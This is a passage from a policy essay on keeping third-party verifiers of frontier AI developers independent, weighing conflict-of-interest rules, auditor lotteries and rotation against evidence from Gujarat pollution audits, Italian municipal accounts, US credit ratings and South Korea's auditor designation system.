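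Suppose 200 people could competently lead or join a frontier audit, and 80 of them work for developers. Of the other 120, 40 still own shares in a developer, another 20 left one within the past two years, and another 20 have a partner or close relative at one. Strict rules excluding all three groups would leave 40 people. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI each have six members, so 40 people could form six such teams, leaving four people to inspect anyone else's work. The pool figures are invented, but the real pool is certainly small, and access is of little use to people who don't know what to look for. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has made a similar point about expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

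*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on how California should carry out its frontier AI law, lists 18 writers and advisers. Six of them had changed jobs by the time it came out in November 2026. One had gone to Anthropic, another to the California Office of Emergency Services, and a third, Dean Ball, to OpenAI. Ball's proposal for private governance helped to shape the first SB 813. Another contributor works at Transluce, which is about to assess OpenAI. There is no sign that any of them did anything improper, but strict cooling-off rules could have affected several of these moves.

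Cooling-off periods can apply in either direction. Someone who leaves a developer might have to wait two years before auditing it, and an auditor might have to wait before joining a former client. American accounting rules have a version of the second restriction, under which a firm can't audit a company if one of the company's top executives worked on its audit for that firm in the previous year. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

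Barring evaluation staff from working for developers for two years after they leave could deter some experts from becoming evaluators, because developers can pay far more than nonprofits. Evaluation organisations could offer higher salaries to make up for this, but they would then need more income.

Regulators could write the rules so that they exclude fewer experts. They could give new evaluators a deadline to sell their shares, instead of turning them away, and keep them off frontier audits until they had sold. They could also limit the cooling-off rule to a person's former employer. In the example above, the 20 people who had recently left a developer could then audit the other five developers.

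## Assigning auditors at random

Share bans, income caps and cooling-off periods all let the developer choose its verifier. Under random assignment, a public body would instead draw each developer's verifier by lot from a pool of qualified firms, and the developer would have to accept the result. A verifier could no longer lose its next contract by writing an adverse report, so q in the leniency condition would fall to roughly zero.

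Few governments have tried assigning auditors of any kind at random. The best-known test took place in India, and it changed several other things at the same time.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to get a private audit every year. Auditors visit in three seasons, measure the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules included several safeguards that lawmakers now propose for AI. Auditors needed the board's approval, renewed every two years, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could also disqualify them for false reports.

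But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the results. The average plant paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost an estimated 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were therefore probably making up at least some of their figures.

With the board's help, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system. Their sample was all 473 small and medium-sized plants that needed this kind of audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly chose about half for the new system, which gave them 233 treatment plants and 240 control plants. The treatment plants faced four changes:

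- The researchers drew an auditor at random for each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

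For the back-checks, the college staff went to the same chimney or outlet as the auditor, typically ten days later, and measured the same pollutants by the same methods. Towards the end of the second year, they also did this at a sample of control plants, where auditors did not expect it. This let the researchers compare what auditors reported with measurements close to the true pollution levels under both systems. A separate survey measured emissions at both groups of plants about six months after the last audits.

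Auditors reported that 93 per cent of the control plants met the legal limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Auditors had put most of their readings just under the limit, which was low enough to show compliance but not so low as to raise suspicion.

| | Control plants | Treatment plants |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors put between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit | 73% | 39% |
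| Particle readings that back-checks found in that range | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was much less likely to report that a plant met the limits if the plant was in the treatment group. So honest firms moving to the new system can't explain the result.

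The treatment plants also polluted less, with emissions in the final survey averaging 0.21 standard deviations below those of the control plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. For one common measure of water pollution it was 203 milligrams per litre, against a legal limit of 30, so a drop of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre.) Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The difference is also partly due to a few very dirty control plants. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

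The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. They had the most to fear from an honest report, since the board threatened to close a plant or cut off its power more than 70 per cent of the time when it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 per cent of the time when the plant was less than 50 per cent over. Honest audits seem to change behaviour only when somebody acts on them. The FRONTIER Act has no fine for ignoring a verifier's recommendations, so the government might learn more about dangerous models from better audits without the models becoming safer.

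### What the experiment can't separate

In the Gujarat experiment, every plant in the treatment group got random assignment together with higher auditor pay and back-checks, so the experiment can't show what random assignment would have achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues make this point themselves, and they expected these measures to depend on one another. An auditor assigned at random but paid the old fee would still have lost money by taking every reading. One who was paid well but never checked could have kept the extra money and invented the figures. Back-checks would have been less effective if plants had still chosen their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still have brought in work.

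Two comparisons hint at what the separate parts of the package did. Auditors at treatment plants reported higher pollution, by about 0.26 standard deviations, just as the accuracy bonus began. Auditors whose work had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at control plants, perhaps because they realised they might be checked there too. Neither comparison was randomised, so this evidence is much weaker than the main result, but it suggests that random assignment without checks or rewards for accuracy would achieve less than the full package did.

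Pollution is also unusually easy to check, since a second team can measure the same chimney's emissions. A second verifier could repeat a test of whether an AI model gives out dangerous instructions, but no instrument measures whether a developer's remaining risk is acceptable.

The new system appears to have been worth its cost. Duflo and colleagues estimate the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, although they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the results might fade after the two years they studied, for example if the back-checkers started colluding with the auditors.

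### From one state to a national rule

The pollution board approved the changes in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a nonprofit that helped to fund the experiment. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the regulator can decide who audits a particular plant, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network to which the experiment's researchers belong. Plants pay a fixed price for the audit. Neither organisation reports the most important follow-up, whether the permanent scheme has worked as well as the experiment did.

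According to 3ie, Gujarat was willing to change partly because the factories, the auditors and the board all agreed that the old system was useless. AI developers and verifiers have not reached a similar agreement about their own system.

India's national government has since adopted the idea. Rules from its Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require "a random assignment method" for matching environmental auditors with projects, subject to conflict-of-interest exclusions. The rules also mention audits done "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company behind the project. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can hire auditors to check their own compliance. If a company could submit such an audit in place of a randomly assigned one, random assignment would achieve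 little.

The scheme has been slow to start. In March 2026 the government chose the National Productivity Council to run it, and in late May the council was still promising that application forms for auditors would be available soon.

### Italian town halls

Evidence from Italy comes closer to testing assignment alone. Italian municipalities must have professional accountants audit their budgets, and until 2012 the mayor's majority on the local council chose the auditors. During the European debt crisis, the national government replaced this system with a lottery. Each municipality switched when its current auditor's three-year term ended, so some switched in late 2012 and others as late as 2015. Researchers could therefore compare municipalities that had switched with similar ones that had not.

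The lottery ended many close ties between auditors and the towns they audited. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that the share of auditors who lived in the town they audited fell from 31 per cent to less than 1 per cent. The share serving a second term in the same town fell from 57 to 1 per cent, and the share with the same surname as a local politician fell from 7 to 1 per cent. Towns with a randomly chosen auditor improved their budget surpluses by about 8 per cent and spent 9 per cent more on repaying debt, mainly by collecting more property tax from people who had been avoiding it.

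Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, studied the same reform and found that reported surpluses fell. They think the new auditors stopped towns from hiding bad news. The effect was concentrated in central and southern Italy, where the digits in the accounts also began to look less like invented numbers.

The two studies measured surpluses differently and used different comparison towns, which may explain part of the disagreement. Both suggest that auditors became stricter once mayors stopped choosing them, but it is hard to be confident about what happened to the towns' real finances.

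Unlike in Gujarat, the reform did not change who paid the auditors. Towns still did, within the same national limits on fees. But the reform also ended reappointment and added some requirements for experience, so it wasn't a pure test of the lottery either. Vannutelli also found that the reform had more effect where the last auditor chosen under the old system had been in a first term. This is what the leniency condition would predict, since those auditors could still hope to be reappointed.

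### The plan for credit ratings

The United States nearly introduced assigned credit ratings after the 2008 financial crisis. Rating agencies had given top grades to many mortgage-backed securities that soon collapsed. In May 2010, the Senate passed an amendment by Al Franken, a Minnesota Democrat, that would have created a board mostly of investors' representatives. The board would have chosen, possibly by lottery or rotation, which agency gave each new security of this kind its first rating. The issuer would still have paid the agency but could no longer have picked it.

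The amendment was dropped in negotiations with the House of Representatives. Instead, Section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law Congress passed that July, required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea for up to two years. The SEC was then to set up an assignment system as it judged "necessary or appropriate" in the public interest or to protect investors.

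The SEC's staff published their report on 18 December 2012, about five months late. According to the law firm Orrick, the report weighed three options: an assignment system, changes to an existing SEC programme on conflicts of interest, and other payment methods that would reward agencies for accuracy. As *SEC Issues Special Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* notes, it made no definitive recommendation. It proposed a roundtable of supporters and critics as the next step. The SEC held the roundtable in May 2013 but never adopted an assignment system.

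The wording of section 939F largely explains this, because it let the SEC decide whether a system was necessary. The staff's report gave the commissioners no clear reason to choose one. By then the crisis was four years old, and political pressure had faded.

The market was also badly suited to a lottery. Ten agencies had registered with the SEC by the end of 2013, but S&P, Moody's and Fitch dominated, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Notes Progress, Room for Improvement at Credit Rating Agencies* (2013). A lottery with equal odds would have given 70% of assignments to small agencies that many investors hardly knew, while weighting the odds by size would have sent most of the work to the three agencies whose ratings had failed before the crisis.

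### Has anyone proposed this for AI?

Nobody seems to have published a detailed proposal to choose frontier AI auditors by lottery, although Raji and colleagues want to stop developers from choosing their own auditors, and California's AB 1 would do so. The summary of AB 1 does not specify how the state would pick its evaluators. An official who picks them personally can also be biased or face pressure from the developer, so AB 1 would still benefit from a lottery.

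Brundage and colleagues want "standardized terms of engagement that prevent companies from shopping for favorable auditors". Standard terms would stop a developer from offering one verifier less access than another, but the developer could still hire whichever one it expected to be most lenient. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a payment model, but call for urgent research into the question, with progress by the end of 2026. AI Frontiers instead proposes compulsory liability insurance, which would make insurers risk their own money on a developer's safety.

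### How a lottery could work

A lottery for verifiers could run as follows:

1. The regulator lists every licensed verifier able to lead a frontier audit. Taking part is a condition of the licence, so verifiers can't avoid difficult developers.
2. It rules out any pairing with a conflict of interest, such as a consulting contract or a recent job. It also rules out pairings in which the verifier couldn't keep that developer's material secure.
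3. It limits how many developers each verifier can take, based on the verifier's staff.
4. It sets the fee for each audit in advance, according to the amount of work.
5. It publishes the permitted pairings and the program that will make the draw. The program then uses a random number that nobody could have known beforehand, such as the result of a public lottery, so that anyone can rerun the draw and check it.
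6. The developer and the verifier have ten working days to challenge the result. They must show an undisclosed conflict, a security failing or a mistake in the draw.

Suppose there are four developers, A to D, and six verifiers, each of which can audit at most one developer. Verifier 6 has no staff free this year. Verifier 1 can't audit A because its chief tester worked there until recently, and verifier 2 can't audit B because it sells B consulting. Verifier 3 lacks rooms secure enough for A and B, which have the most dangerous models. Verifier 4 can't audit D because its director is married to an executive there.

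The obvious method is to draw a verifier for each developer in turn, but this can reach a dead end. If C drew verifier 5, D drew 1 and A drew 4, no eligible verifier would remain for B. It is better to list every complete set of pairings that obeys the rules and draw one set. In this example there are 36, which give each pairing the following chance:

| Developer | Verifier 1 | Verifier 2 | Verifier 3 | Verifier 4 | Verifier 5 |
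|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Excluded | 39% | Excluded | 33% | 28% |
| B | 39% | Excluded | Excluded | 33% | 28% |
| C | 19% | 19% | 31% | 17% | 14% |
| D | 22% | 22% | 39% | Excluded | 17% |

Suppose the draw pairs A with verifier 4, B with 1, C with 5 and D with 2. Developer A then shows that verifier 4 has an undisclosed contract with it. Verifier 3 is the only one without a client, but it isn't secure enough for A, so the regulator has to run the draw again using the 24 sets that don't pair A with verifier 4. Italy has an easier method. It draws three names for each post and goes down the list if the first can't serve, but this works only with a large pool.

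The grounds for challenge have to be narrow because even one veto without a stated reason would bring back much of the bias from shopping. In the earlier example, three honest verifiers had estimates of 2, 5 and 8 per cent, and a lottery among them would produce the correct average of 5 per cent. A developer with one such veto would use it on the strictest verifier, and the average would fall to 3.5 per cent. With two vetoes, it could get the estimate of 2 per cent every time, as it would if it chose the verifier itself.

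A developer might also create conflicts deliberately. If A were afraid of drawing verifier 4, it could offer that verifier a small consulting job a month before the draw. The job would disqualify verifier 4 and leave A with only two possible verifiers. The rules should ban licensed verifiers from doing any work for frontier developers other than verification. If a developer hires someone away from a verifier, the regulator should, where possible, remove that person's close colleagues from the audit instead of excluding the whole firm.

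The fee also has to cover the cost of the audit. A verifier paid $2 million whether it audited a small developer or one five times as large would cut corners at the larger one, as Gujarat's auditors did when plants paid them less than an audit cost. In the experiment, the researchers set the fee by estimating the cost of an average plant's audit from official sampling charges and adding a small margin. A regulator could set fees for AI audits in a similar way, based on staff time, computing power and security costs, but it would have to update the estimate often.

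Verifiers should need a good reason to turn down an assignment. In Italy, about a fifth of the auditors drawn first declined, most often because the town was far away. This caused few problems, as fewer than 3 per cent of towns needed a new draw. But with five verifiers for four developers, two refusals would leave a developer without an audit. Allowing refusals would also let developers influence the outcome of the draw by being unpleasant to work with.

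### Expertise and the cost of learning

A lottery might assign a verifier that specialises in cybersecurity to a developer whose main risk is biological weapons. A developer that chooses its own verifier can look for the right expertise, though it may not do so.

The Italian reform reduced this problem by requiring more experience for larger towns. To audit a town with more than 15,000 people, an accountant needed ten years of professional registration and two earlier municipal appointments. According to a later summary by Vannutelli, the reform had more effect where auditors had more expertise, which supports the worry about mismatches. But among small towns, most of the improvement came from those that drew an auditor new to municipal work. These newcomers had about as much general accounting experience as the old auditors, so general competence may matter more than knowing the local system.

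For AI, the regulator could hold stratified draws, with a separate pool for each skill. One draw would choose the lead verifier, and others would choose specialists in fields such as biology and cybersecurity to work under it. But each pool would be smaller. If only two teams were qualified to assess biological risks, a developer would have a 50 per cent chance of getting the one it preferred.

A new verifier also needs time to learn how a developer trains, tests and releases its models. If this took three months, verifiers would lose a quarter of their time under a yearly lottery, but only a twelfth if the draw were held every three years. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors have a lot to learn about a client. Complete records would also help, since a new verifier could start from its predecessor's working papers instead of asking the developer to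 explain everything again.

### Secrets passing between rivals

Developers would probably object most strongly that a lottery could expose their secrets to competitors. In the example, verifier 5 has about a 54 per cent chance of working inside two different developers after two draws. Its staff would still remember what they had learned at the first developer, even if they tried to keep it confidential.

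Even in an ordinary market, a verifier with several clients learns several companies' secrets, and financial auditors often work for direct competitors. But a company that chooses its own auditor can avoid one it doesn't trust, and random assignment would remove that protection.

The regulator could reduce the risk by having verifiers read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises and keep only their notes on it, under the regulator's seal. It could also require verifiers to assign different staff to different developers. Separate staff would be expensive for small verifiers and might be impossible for those with only one team that understood the subject. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI already accept that METR works with both of them.

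### Rewards for good work

In an ordinary market, a good verifier can win more clients or charge more. Some evidence suggests that even in Gujarat's corrupt market, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge a little more. A lottery with equal odds and fixed fees would remove this reward. It would also guarantee clients to the worst verifier that kept its licence, so the licensing standard would matter more.

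One solution is to give verifiers with better records a higher chance of being assigned. If three eligible verifiers had earned three, two and one lottery tickets for the quality of their past work, their chances of being assigned to a developer would be 50, 33 and 17 per cent. The regulator could also pay verifiers for accuracy, as happened in the second year of the Gujarat experiment.

Both methods depend on how the regulator measures quality. If it asked developers how satisfied they were, verifiers would again have a reason to please developers. If it counted the problems found, verifiers would exaggerate minor ones. A score based on back-checks would be better, but a verifier might do only one audit a year, so it could take many years to distinguish a good verifier from a lucky one. It would probably make sense to start with nearly equal odds and use the scores mainly to remove verifiers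 that did badly. Newcomers would also need a minimum chance of selection, since they would have no record.

### A very small pool

Italy had more than 150,000 accountants who could legally do the work, and almost 14,000 new people signed up for the lottery. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the main organisations testing frontier AI for safety had only a few hundred full-time staff between them, many of whom worked for governments. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20.

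The most serious practical objection is that a developer may have too few eligible verifiers. If there are only two, the one not chosen will probably get the job next time, so the developer has good reason to stay friendly with both. If there is only one, random assignment is impossible. The regulator might also start ignoring minor conflicts of interest to keep enough verifiers in the pool, and it would find it harder to revoke a licence.

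A lottery might enlarge the pool of auditors. Newcomers to Italian municipal auditing no longer had to know the mayor to get work, and they soon made up about 60 per cent of the list. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the new system than it had room for, partly because it paid better. A new AI verifier would likewise not need to persuade a developer to hire it. But becoming competent to audit a frontier developer takes much longer than joining a list of auditors.

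Until the pool is larger, the regulator could use the lottery for only part of each audit. The developer might keep its existing verifier while a randomly drawn team examined one important claim, such as whether the developer's safeguards against biological misuse worked. This would need fewer people and let the regulator test the draw and the security rules before relying on them completely.

### Dependence on the industry

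Even perfectly random assignment would leave verifiers dependent on AI developers as a group. All of their income from frontier AI work would come from auditing a handful of companies, whether those companies paid them directly or through a fund. If the developers persuaded legislators that the audits were unfair, every verifier could lose that business.

This pressure is much weaker than the fear of losing a client. In the earlier example, an honest adverse report cost a verifier an average of $9 million in future profits. Suppose that under a lottery the verifier's future work is worth $18 million, as much as the client was in that example, and that an adverse report adds a 1 per cent chance that legislators will abolish the audits. The report then costs the verifier $180,000 on average. If there is a 10 per cent chance that someone discovers leniency, a penalty of more than $1.8 million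 would deter it, compared with $90 million in the earlier example.

The Gujarat experiment gives some grounds for optimism. Many of its auditors were still selling audits to control plants in the same industry and cities, yet they reported much more honestly on the plants assigned to them. But four AI developers could punish a strict auditor together far more easily than hundreds of small factories could, for example by all refusing to hire its former staff. Audit staff who hoped for a job in the industry might then go easy on every developer, since any of them could be a future employer.

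Verifiers with other business interests in the industry would have another reason to be lenient. A verifier that audited one developer but hoped to sell consulting to another might go easy on the first to avoid a reputation for harshness, so the ban on consulting has to cover the whole industry, as does the ban on owning shares.

The companies can also lobby to weaken the lottery. In December 2019, after about seven years under a lottery, Italy's larger municipalities used negotiations with the national government over its budget measures to regain the right to choose the heads of their audit committees. AI developers are far richer than Italian towns, so a law that created a lottery for verifiers would need to make it hard for a later government to quietly let developers choose their verifiers again.

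## Rotating auditors and limiting their terms

A developer that chooses its own verifier could keep the same one for decades, and even a lottery can pick the same verifier several times in a row. Many countries therefore limit how long an auditor may serve one company. Researchers have studied these limits far more than lotteries because the limits are much more common, but the results are less encouraging than those from Gujarat.

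### How years with one client change an auditor

Auditors who stay for a long time tend to make friends with the people they audit, as Arthur Andersen's staff did at Enron. Some start hoping for a job at the company they audit. Long-serving auditors also have past opinions to defend. For example, a verifier that approved a developer's filters last year has to admit a mistake if it now finds that the filters never worked.

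Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could lose its licence for admitting that its earlier finding no longer holds, even though the bill requires it to report this. A new verifier could report the same problem at no risk to itself.

But auditors also learn a lot from long service. If an engineer says that a monitoring system raised only three alerts in March because customers were behaving well, a new auditor may believe it. An auditor who has worked at the company for two years may remember that the system usually raises fifty a month, and ask whether it was switched off.

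Where the developer still chooses the verifier, a term limit also reduces the financial reward for leniency. In the earlier example, a client that brought in $2 million of profit a year was worth $18 million, because the verifier could hope to keep it indefinitely. With only k years left after the current report, it is worth

m·d·(1 − d^k)/(1 − d)

The table keeps the other assumptions of that example.

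| Point in the term | Value of the remaining years | Penalty needed to deter leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Any year, with no limit | $18 million | $90 million |
| First year of ten | $11 million | $55 million |
| First year of five | $6.2 million | $31 million |
| Last year but one | $1.8 million | $9 million |
| Last year | Nothing | Nothing |

A ten-year limit therefore leaves most of the temptation in place in the early years. The last row also holds only if the verifier wants nothing more from the developer. If the verifier can return after a break, or its staff hope for jobs with the developer, it is under some pressure even when it writes its final report.

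### Rotating the partner, the firm or the team

The mildest form of rotation keeps the accounting firm but replaces the lead partner, the senior person who leads the audit and takes responsibility for it. This breaks the closest friendships, but the firm still wants to keep the client, and the new partner may have to criticise a colleague's work. Replacing the whole team breaks more friendships but doesn't change the firm's interest in keeping the client. Only replacing the firm ends that interest, and it costs the most because everybody has to start again.

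The United States requires audit partners to rotate. Its accounting profession introduced the practice in the 1970s, as Gipper, Hail and Leuz explain in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017). Before the Enron scandal, a lead partner could normally serve for up to seven years and return after two. Congress responded to the scandal with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which cut the limit to five years, and the SEC's rules require five years away before returning. The same limits apply to the review partner, who checks the lead partner's work.

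The European Union's audit regulation, published on EUR-Lex, requires all three forms. A firm may audit a listed company or another "public-interest entity" for up to ten years, and must then wait four years before auditing it again. The lead partner must leave the audit after seven years and may not return for three. The firm must also gradually replace its senior staff on the audit.

National governments can shorten the ten-year limit, but they can also extend it to 20 years for companies that put the audit out to public tender, or to 24 for companies that hire at least two firms to audit them jointly. A regulator can add another two years in exceptional cases. The tender rules don't stop the existing firm from winning, so where the government allows the extension, a company that holds a tender can keep the same auditor for 20 years.

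In 2011, the PCAOB, the American board that oversees auditors, also considered requiring companies to rotate audit firms and asked for comments on whether term limits would make auditors more independent. Business groups replied that new auditors would need time to learn each company's affairs and that audits would get worse in the meantime. On 8 July 2013, the House of Representatives voted 321–62 for a bill that would have barred the PCAOB from requiring firm rotation. The bill's supporters argued that rotation would be expensive, disruptive and unworkable with so few large audit firms. Its opponents thought that companies and their auditors had already grown too close. The bill did not become law, but the PCAOB still never required firm rotation.

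The argument about numbers is even stronger for frontier AI, where only two or three verifiers might be able to audit a whole developer.

### What rotation does to the quality of audits

Gipper and colleagues had unusually good data on partners, because the PCAOB gave them access to confidential records of who led each audit. They followed 3,333 clients of six large American firms from 2008 to 2014 and found 3,852 changes of partner, 62 per cent of them because of the five-year limit.

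They measured audit quality in several ways, such as how often companies later corrected their accounts and how often PCAOB inspectors found fault with an audit. They also looked at accruals, the parts of a company's profit that depend on timing and on estimates, such as how many customers will never pay. Unusually large accruals can mean that managers are making the results look better than they are and the auditor is letting them.

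On average, audits got no worse over a partner's five years. The study also found little sign that new partners noticed things their predecessors had missed, except that companies announced more corrections in the two years after a change of partner. The study should have been able to detect quite small effects, such as a yearly change in one measure of accruals worth 0.07 per cent of a company's assets.

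But this doesn't mean partners could safely stay for 20 years. The rules forced everyone in the sample to leave after five, and this limit may have kept the quality steady. American auditors also face inspections and large lawsuits, which might restrain a partner who has become too friendly with a client. Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would have immunity from most lawsuits and no routine inspections, so familiarity might do more harm there.

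Rotation did lower fees and raise working hours in a new partner's first year, but both trends then reversed. With large, complicated clients, firms often had the new partner "shadow" the old one before taking over. The extra work came before the handover, and hours didn't jump afterwards as they did with smaller clients.

The data also include 431 changes of audit firm, which were more disruptive. Fees were much lower and hours much higher in the first year, and PCAOB inspectors were more likely to find fault with the new firm's work. The new firm was also more likely to report a serious weakness in the company's financial controls. It may have made more mistakes but also noticed problems the old firm had missed. These companies weren't a random sample, though, and some may have changed auditors because they were already in trouble.

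Gipper and colleagues list earlier studies in which compulsory partner rotation improved audits, made them worse or had no effect. The evidence on compulsory firm rotation is also mixed. South Korea introduced it in 2006, and some research found that audit quality fell. In the Netherlands, where many listed companies changed audit firms before the EU rule required it, a survey found broad support for rotation, but this doesn't show that rotation improved audits.

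All of these studies infer audit quality from indirect signs, because nobody can remeasure a company's true profits the way back-checkers in Gujarat remeasured pollution. The studies could therefore miss small effects of rotation in either direction.

### South Korea's six-plus-three system

South Korea comes closest to a working system of rotating assignment. A listed company chooses its own auditor for six years, and then the financial regulator picks one for the next three. This "periodic designation" was a response to a 5.7 trillion won accounting fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding that the company's auditor had missed, according to Asia Economy's *Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years*. The regulator began assigning auditors under the system in 2020. It doesn't choose them by lottery, and the company still has to agree on a fee with its assigned auditor.

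Average audit fees rose by 84.1 per cent and average audit hours by 38.4 per cent between 2017 and 2021, according to a Korean Accounting Association study for the regulator, described in Asia Economy's *Dimmed Accounting Reform*. Designation caused only part of these increases, because other reforms, including a system of standard audit hours, took effect at around the same time. But the fees of auditors assigned under periodic designation rose by 44.85 per cent in 2020 alone, and the study concluded that companies had lost their bargaining power.

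Verifiers can easily overcharge a company that can't go elsewhere, so a regulator that assigns verifiers has a strong reason to fix their fees too, as in Gujarat.

The evidence on audit quality is much less clear. The Association found that accruals that depend on managers' discretion fell in 2019 and 2020, which might mean audits improved, but it reached no firm conclusion. Companies replied that assigned auditors might just be insisting on the most cautious treatment of every item.

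Later studies disagree too. Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, looked at whether companies smoothed their profits to make them seem steadier, and found that designation went together with better reporting. *The Audit Quality of Periodically Designated and Freely Contracting Companies*, a Korean-language study, compared companies with and without assigned auditors before and after the change. It found that designation improved audit quality, but that quality fell again once designation ended. The leniency condition would predict this, because an auditor has more reason to please a company that can choose its auditor again.

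*Three-Year Audit Quality under Periodic Designation* (2025), which covers listed companies from 2017 to 2022, found that audit quality fell on average after the regulator assigned an auditor. But it improved at companies whose previous auditor had served for at least six years. One plausible explanation is that every new auditor needs time to learn about the company, and only companies with a long-serving auditor benefit enough from a fresh look to make up for this.

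South Korea counts the years in which a company has chosen its own auditor, even if it changed auditors during that time, so it can force a company that has just changed auditors to change again. The study recommends limiting designation to companies that have kept the same auditor for six years. That seems sensible, although the Association's earlier research found that the previous auditor's length of service made no significant difference.

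Some of the benefit may come before the new auditor arrives. Kim and Yoo (2022), in *The Effect of Possible Auditor Designation on the Conservatism of Financial Statements*, found that existing auditors became more cautious when the regulator might soon assign a successor. A strict successor could contradict the existing auditors, which might force the company to correct its accounts and expose those auditors to lawsuits.

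Companies made a related argument about the Association's results, which also showed an improvement in the year before designation. They said the prospect of any replacement had caused the improvement, and that the regulator didn't need to choose the replacement. They may be partly right. But a company that picks its own new auditor can look for one that is unlikely to reopen old questions, so the outgoing auditor would have less to fear.

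### How South Korea has loosened the rules

Lee reports in *Research Service on 'Periodic Designation System Relaxation'* that the Association's researchers suggested extending the period in which companies choose their own auditors from six years to nine, or cutting the assigned period from three years to two. They saw no significant difference in quality between an assigned auditor's second and third years. They also worried that the regulator was choosing the auditors for more than half of all audits, even though free choice was supposed to be the country's norm.

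The government chose a narrower change. A company whose audit committee and accounting controls score at least 800 out of 1,000 can postpone designation once, for three years. Asia Economy's *'Periodic Designation System' Grace Period Criteria Revealed* reported that 35 to 40 companies were expected to pass. In September 2025, the regulator approved the first three, according to Asia Economy's *KT&G, KB Financial Group, and Hyundai Motor Securities Granted Three-Year Deferral*.

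In AI, an exemption for well-run companies would probably go to the developers with the best paperwork. The regulator would also need to know already which developers are well run, and it relies on the auditors to find that out.

Asia Economy's *FSS Issues Advance Notification of Auditor Designations to 1,230 Companies* reports that the regulator notified 1,230 companies that it would choose their auditors for the 2026 financial year. Of these, 506 had reached the end of the period in which they could choose their own. The other 724 fell under a separate, older system that began as a punishment and now covers many different circumstances.

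When the three assigned years end and companies can choose their own auditors again, audit firms compete for them by cutting prices. Choi Woon-yeol, who heads South Korea's institute of accountants, proposed in June 2026 that the regulator stop assigning companies to firms that offer extreme discounts, according to Metro Seoul's *Excessive Competition That Harms Audit Quality Must Be Stopped* (2026). His concern is reasonable if lower fees lead auditors to do less work, though accountants also benefit from higher fees.

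The regulator seems to share it. In October, it announced that it would examine the accounts of companies whose audit hours had dropped sharply (Park, *Regulator to Check Companies Whose Audit Hours Have Plunged*, 2026). Companies were also demanding lower fees because auditors now use AI. On 30 November, Edaily reported that the regulator would reconsider the whole system from 2027 (*Regulator Checks Underpriced Audits Ahead of a Full Review of Designation*, 2026). It cited research that found much higher fees but no confirmed improvement in quality.

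South Korea's experience suggests that alternating between assigned and chosen auditors is risky. If auditors are strict only when the regulator assigns them, a developer could fix its most visible problems for the assigned verifier and then hire a more lenient one. A regime that adopted assignment would do better to keep it permanently.

### Examiners who work inside banks

Government examiners who spend years at one large bank are the nearest equivalent to evaluators embedded at AI developers, and bank regulators have worried for much longer about how this closeness affects examiners.

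American bank regulators rotate many of their examiners. Starling Insights reports that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits and supervises many banks, must rotate its examiners-in-charge but not the case managers who oversee large institutions. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency rotate staff in comparable jobs.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) criticised this gap in 2024. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* quotes the GAO's warning that case managers who stay with one bank for long risk becoming close to its management. Several examiners said that managers had overruled their assessments without consulting them or giving adequate support. These accounts can't show how much of the problem came from long assignments, since a new manager can overrule an examiner too. But they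 show that rotating examiners isn't enough if the person who decides what to do with their findings is never rotated.

Better evidence on changing supervisors comes from state-chartered American banks, which state and federal regulators take turns supervising on a schedule fixed in advance. Federal regulators downgraded the banks' ratings about twice as often as state regulators did, and the banks reported more bad loans under federal supervision. Because both regulators supervised the same banks and the banks couldn't choose the timing, the gap mostly reflects differences between the supervisors.

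An AI regulator could use rotation in the same way. If one verifier repeatedly found serious problems that the previous verifier had missed, the regulator would have reason to check whether the previous one had been lenient. It would need to see this pattern at several developers, because a frontier developer's models and safeguards may have changed by the time the second verifier arrives.

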